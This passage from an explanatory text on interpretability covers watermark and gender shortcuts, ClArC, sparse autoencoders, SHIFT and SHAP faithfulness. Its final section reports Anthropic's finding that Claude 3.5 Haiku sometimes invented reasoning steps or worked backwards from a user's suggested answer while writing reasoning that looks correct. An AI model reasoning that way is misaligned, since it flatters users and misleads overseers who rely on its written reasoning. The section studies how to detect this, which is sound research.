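| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they reported the highest confidence, about 77%. All participants knew which cue to look for, so the study resembles the part of Adebayo and colleagues' study in which people were warned about the planted cues. CRP did well in this study, but the result does not show that people would notice a border nobody had mentioned. Lapuschkin, who led the study of the horse photographs, co-wrote the paper.

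### The watermark on the cartons

A cue may not correspond to any single channel. ImageNet's pictures of cartons often carry watermarks in Chinese characters, and Anders and colleagues found that VGG-16 used these watermarks to recognise the class. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues looked for this cue in combinations of channels.

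At any position in the image, the activations of a layer's channels form a vector *a*. LRP also supplies a second vector *c*, which describes how strongly the class score responds to each activation, and the total relevance is the sum of the products *aⱼ* × *cⱼ*. The researchers divide the space of activations into groups of perpendicular directions. If the columns of the matrix *Uₖ* are the directions in group *k*, the relevance of that group is

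Rₖ = (Uₖᵀ a) · (Uₖᵀ c)

For example, let *a* = (2, 1) and *c* = (1, 3), so the total relevance is 2 + 3 = 5. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the vectors have components 2 and 3, which gives a relevance of 6. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), the components are −1 and 1, which gives −1. These two relevances also add up to 5, so the method divides the same total differently when the directions change.

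A program then searches for groups of directions that receive high relevance on some of the images, while keeping the groups balanced. For "carton", it used 10,000 vectors from 500 training pictures and divided the space into four groups. In the heatmaps, one group marked the watermark. This group's relevance separated watermarked pictures from others with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four groups made by SpRAy.

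To measure how much VGG-16 relied on the watermark, the researchers combined test pictures of cartons with pictures of the four classes the network most often confused with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. They added watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton pictures, and accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. This insertion test on pixels shows that the network relied on the watermark. The effect on other classes is probably smaller, since these four were the easiest to mistake for cartons.

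They then corrected the class score by subtracting the watermark group's relevance, but only the part above its average for carton pictures:

corrected score = f(x) − max(0, R_watermark − average R_watermark)

This correction recovered 3.6 of the roughly 6 points of lost accuracy. Retraining the network's last layer on watermarked pictures recovered 4.8 points, but it requires making those pictures first. The correction subtracts an attribution score from the output rather than rerunning the network with altered activations, so the improvement is evidence that the score was roughly the right size. The remaining loss suggests that the score was inexact, or that some of the watermark's effect ran through the other three groups.

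### Erasing a direction from the activations

Anders and colleagues developed a more direct correction, *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC). As Delzer and Bender explain, it finds the direction in activation space that goes with the cue, in the same way that TCAV finds a concept. One version adds this direction to the activations during further training, so that the cue no longer distinguishes the classes. The other removes it from a finished network by projection. If *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest projection is

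a′ = a − (v · a) × v

Afterwards, *a′* has no component along *v*, so later layers can't receive the cue through that direction.

Projecting out a direction can produce activations that no input would cause. Take two units with activations (5, 0) and the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The component along *v* is 3, so the projection subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). If these units are ReLUs, they can never output −2.4. The layers above then receive an off-distribution input, as they do when someone pastes a grey square over a photograph.

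One remedy is to set the component along *v* to its average for pictures without the cue, instead of to zero, which usually changes the activations less. As a control, an experimenter can erase random directions, shifting the activations by the same distance, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of X-rays.

*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) reports that corrections applied to every input tend to harm a model's performance because they shift the overall distribution of its activations. It proposes a version of ClArC that corrects activations only under certain conditions, derived from the model's behaviour and explanations of its predictions. With a channel like number 361, for example, a correction could apply to safes but not to pumas.

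These methods also require people to label which training pictures contain the cue, because those labels are used to fit the direction *v*. A developer who can supply the labels has already found the shortcut.

### Features learned by a sparse autoencoder

*Sparse autoencoders* offer a way to look for cues without such labels. A single unit of a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off has mixed effects. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations *x* of a layer as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

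x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each *vᵢ* is a fixed direction called a *feature*, *fᵢ* is its strength on this input, *b* is a constant vector, and *ε* is the part of *x* that the sum does not reproduce. Training penalises the size of *ε* and the total size of the strengths, so only a few features are active at a time. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions. People learn what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it, and crowdworkers found the features considerably easier to interpret than single units.

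Switching off one of these features is also less artificial than switching off an ordinary unit, because most features are zero on most inputs and the layers above regularly receive zeros from them.

The remainder *ε* is the main weakness. It accounted for 1 to 15% of the variation in Pythia-70M's activations. Marks and colleagues treat it as a component in its own right and measure its effect along with those of the features, which shows how much of a behaviour the dictionary leaves unexplained. They calculate how much of a behaviour a set of components *C* reproduces with

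faithfulness = [m(C) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where *m*(*C*) is the model's result when everything outside *C* has its average value, and *m*(nothing) is the result when every component does. In tasks where the model had to match a verb to its subject, fewer than 100 features and remainders reproduced most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 ordinary units reproduced only half. But when the researchers took out the remainders in the model's *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output, performance collapsed. Some of what the model needs for the task is therefore in the part that has no labels, and a shortcut could be there too.

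### A profession classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues used these features to correct a classifier without telling the procedure what was wrong with it. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the biased data.
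2. Estimate the effect of each autoencoder feature on its output, and list the features with large effects.
3. Have a person read what each listed feature responds to and mark the ones that are irrelevant to the task.
4. Set the marked features to zero whenever the classifier runs.

The test data were balanced, with men and women equally common in both professions. The table gives the share of answers that matched the profession, the share that matched the gender (counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female), and the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender.

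| Classifier | Matched profession | Matched gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features removed by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ordinary units removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

We can calculate from the first row how strongly the original classifier relied on gender. Let *c* be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and *d* its accuracy on the other two groups. If all the groups are the same size, the answers match the profession (*c* + *d*)/2 of the time and the gender (*c* + 1 − *d*)/2 of the time. This gives *c* = 99% and *d* = 24%. After the removal, the same calculation gives 92.5% and 84.5%. The classifier lost 6.5 points of accuracy on the biographies that fit the pattern and gained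 60.5 points on those that did not.

The learned features worked much better than ordinary units, even though the researchers chose those units with the help of balanced data, which the person in step 3 did not have. More remarkably, the retrained classifier matched the overall accuracy of one trained on balanced data, although its own training data contained no female professors or male nurses.

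This is the strongest example of a shortcut removed from inside a model. It is also relevant to the problem of unsuspected cues, because nobody had to name gender in advance. The person only had to recognise it in a list of features that the classifier was using. Marks and colleagues note that no balanced examples exist when each class comes from a different source. Early COVID-19 collections were like this.

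But gender is easy to recognise in text. A radiologist might be unable to tell from example images whether a feature responds to a disease or to one manufacturer's scanner, and would then keep the shortcut or delete a valid feature. The result also comes from a very small language model.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rarer features. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.2%, and from 76.0% to 88.5% for the worst group. The new features captured some of what the original autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The comparison is not quite fair, because a program chose the features in the new experiment using balanced data, while the figures for the original autoencoder come from Marks and colleagues, who used features chosen by a person.

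### Whether attribution scores predict measured effects

SHIFT used estimated effects to shorten the list of features that a person had to read. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether several ordinary attribution methods could do the same for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used sentences from film reviews and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the model's seventh layer.

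They first trained two *probes*, which are small classifiers that predict from the autoencoder features whether a review is positive. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer of 32 units. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input then scored the features by their importance to each probe. To measure actual effects, the researchers returned to GPT-2 itself and observed

Δ = score of "wonderful" as the next word − score of "awful" as the next word

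before and after they ablated or steered a feature. For an ablation they set the feature's strength to zero, and for steering they added an amount in proportion to its usual strength. Passing activations through an autoencoder already alters them a little, so they compared each result with a run in which the activations went through the autoencoder without any edit.

In the probe with a hidden layer, the rankings from the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but much less with the measured effects. The table shows the results for steering the 116 most regularly active features that the linear probe used. "Importance" compares the sizes of the scores and effects, and "direction" also accounts for their signs.

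| Probe and score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (identical here) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear: the probe's weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Hidden layer: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Hidden layer: Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Hidden layer: gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. None of the attribution methods reliably showed whether a feature pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". The methods share much of their arithmetic, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

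The failure on direction has a simpler explanation for the linear probe. The researchers averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences, and for a linear probe this average equals

weight × (average strength in the test sentences − average strength in 100 background sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples of the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. Multiplying the weight by that sign destroys the information about direction, which is why the weights alone did better. The difference still tends to be larger in size for features that vary more, which may explain the modest correlation with importance. This result is a good reason not to average signed SHAP scores, but we can learn little from it about SHAP scores for single sentences.

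Xie and Al-Moubayed examined single sentences, using ablation as the intervention. Among features active in the sentence, the correlation between signed SHAP scores and signed effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other. These correlations are low, though higher than those for the averaged scores, which were clearly negative.

They also built 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits with a known effect on sentiment. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. They then checked whether the attribution scores picked out the features whose activation had changed. SHAP reached an AUC of 0.79 for insertions and 0.52 for deletions, hardly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none of which changes enough to stand out. Zhou and colleagues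 had similarly found that the maps usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

A larger problem for the whole comparison is that the attribution scores explain a probe, while the measured effects come from GPT-2. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is exactly the change in the probe's output when one replaces the feature with its background average. The scores were therefore right about the probe, and the low correlations partly reflect differences between the probe and GPT-2. A probe can use a feature that GPT-2 computes but does not use to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

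The measure of the effects was also imperfect, moving in the expected direction for only 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. The correlations depended on which features the researchers tested, and none stayed significant across repeated random draws of 20 features. The study covers one layer of a small model on one task, so it supports only the narrow conclusion that a score computed for a probe is a weak guide to what the same feature does in the language model.

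### Tracing a hint through a language model

Researchers at Anthropic have applied attribution and then intervention to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses *attribution graphs*, which partially trace the steps between a prompt and the model's response. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how the researchers built these graphs. They replaced the model's fully connected layers with *cross-layer transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a layer's output rather than its input. The features active on a given prompt become the points of the graph, and the connections show which features influence others.

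The graphs showed three relationships between the reasoning the model wrote out and what it computed. In some cases, the model performed the steps it described. In others, it made up the steps without regard for whether they were true. In the rest, the user had suggested an answer, and the model worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. Suppose the last step of a calculation is to multiply by 5 and the user suggests that the result is 4. A model that works backwards will write 0.8 as the intermediate result, whatever the correct value is.

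Behavioural tests can show that a hint changed the answer and that the written reasoning did not mention the hint. The graph also shows how the hint reached the intermediate step. This is useful because the written steps can look correct, and a reader who checks only whether 5 × 0.8 is 4 would find no mistake.

A graph is a kind of attribution, though, and the researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses. They test these by changing the activations of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph implies. If a graph shows the model calculating backwards from a suggested answer, the natural test is to suppress the features for that answer, which should change the intermediate result if the graph is right.

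The transcoders only approximate the layers they replace, so a graph may miss part of the computation. Each graph also describes a single prompt, so the hint example shows that the model sometimes reasons backwards from a suggestion, but not how often it does so.

A hint can also affect the answer through several features at once. If suppressing one of them doesn't change the answer, the others may be enough to produce the effect, and Xie and Al-Moubayed warn against concluding from such a result that no feature carries it. The experimenter can suppress the features in groups, but larger groups move the activations further from those the model normally produces. This makes it harder to tell whether the answer changed because the hint's influence was removed or because the model was no longer working normally.
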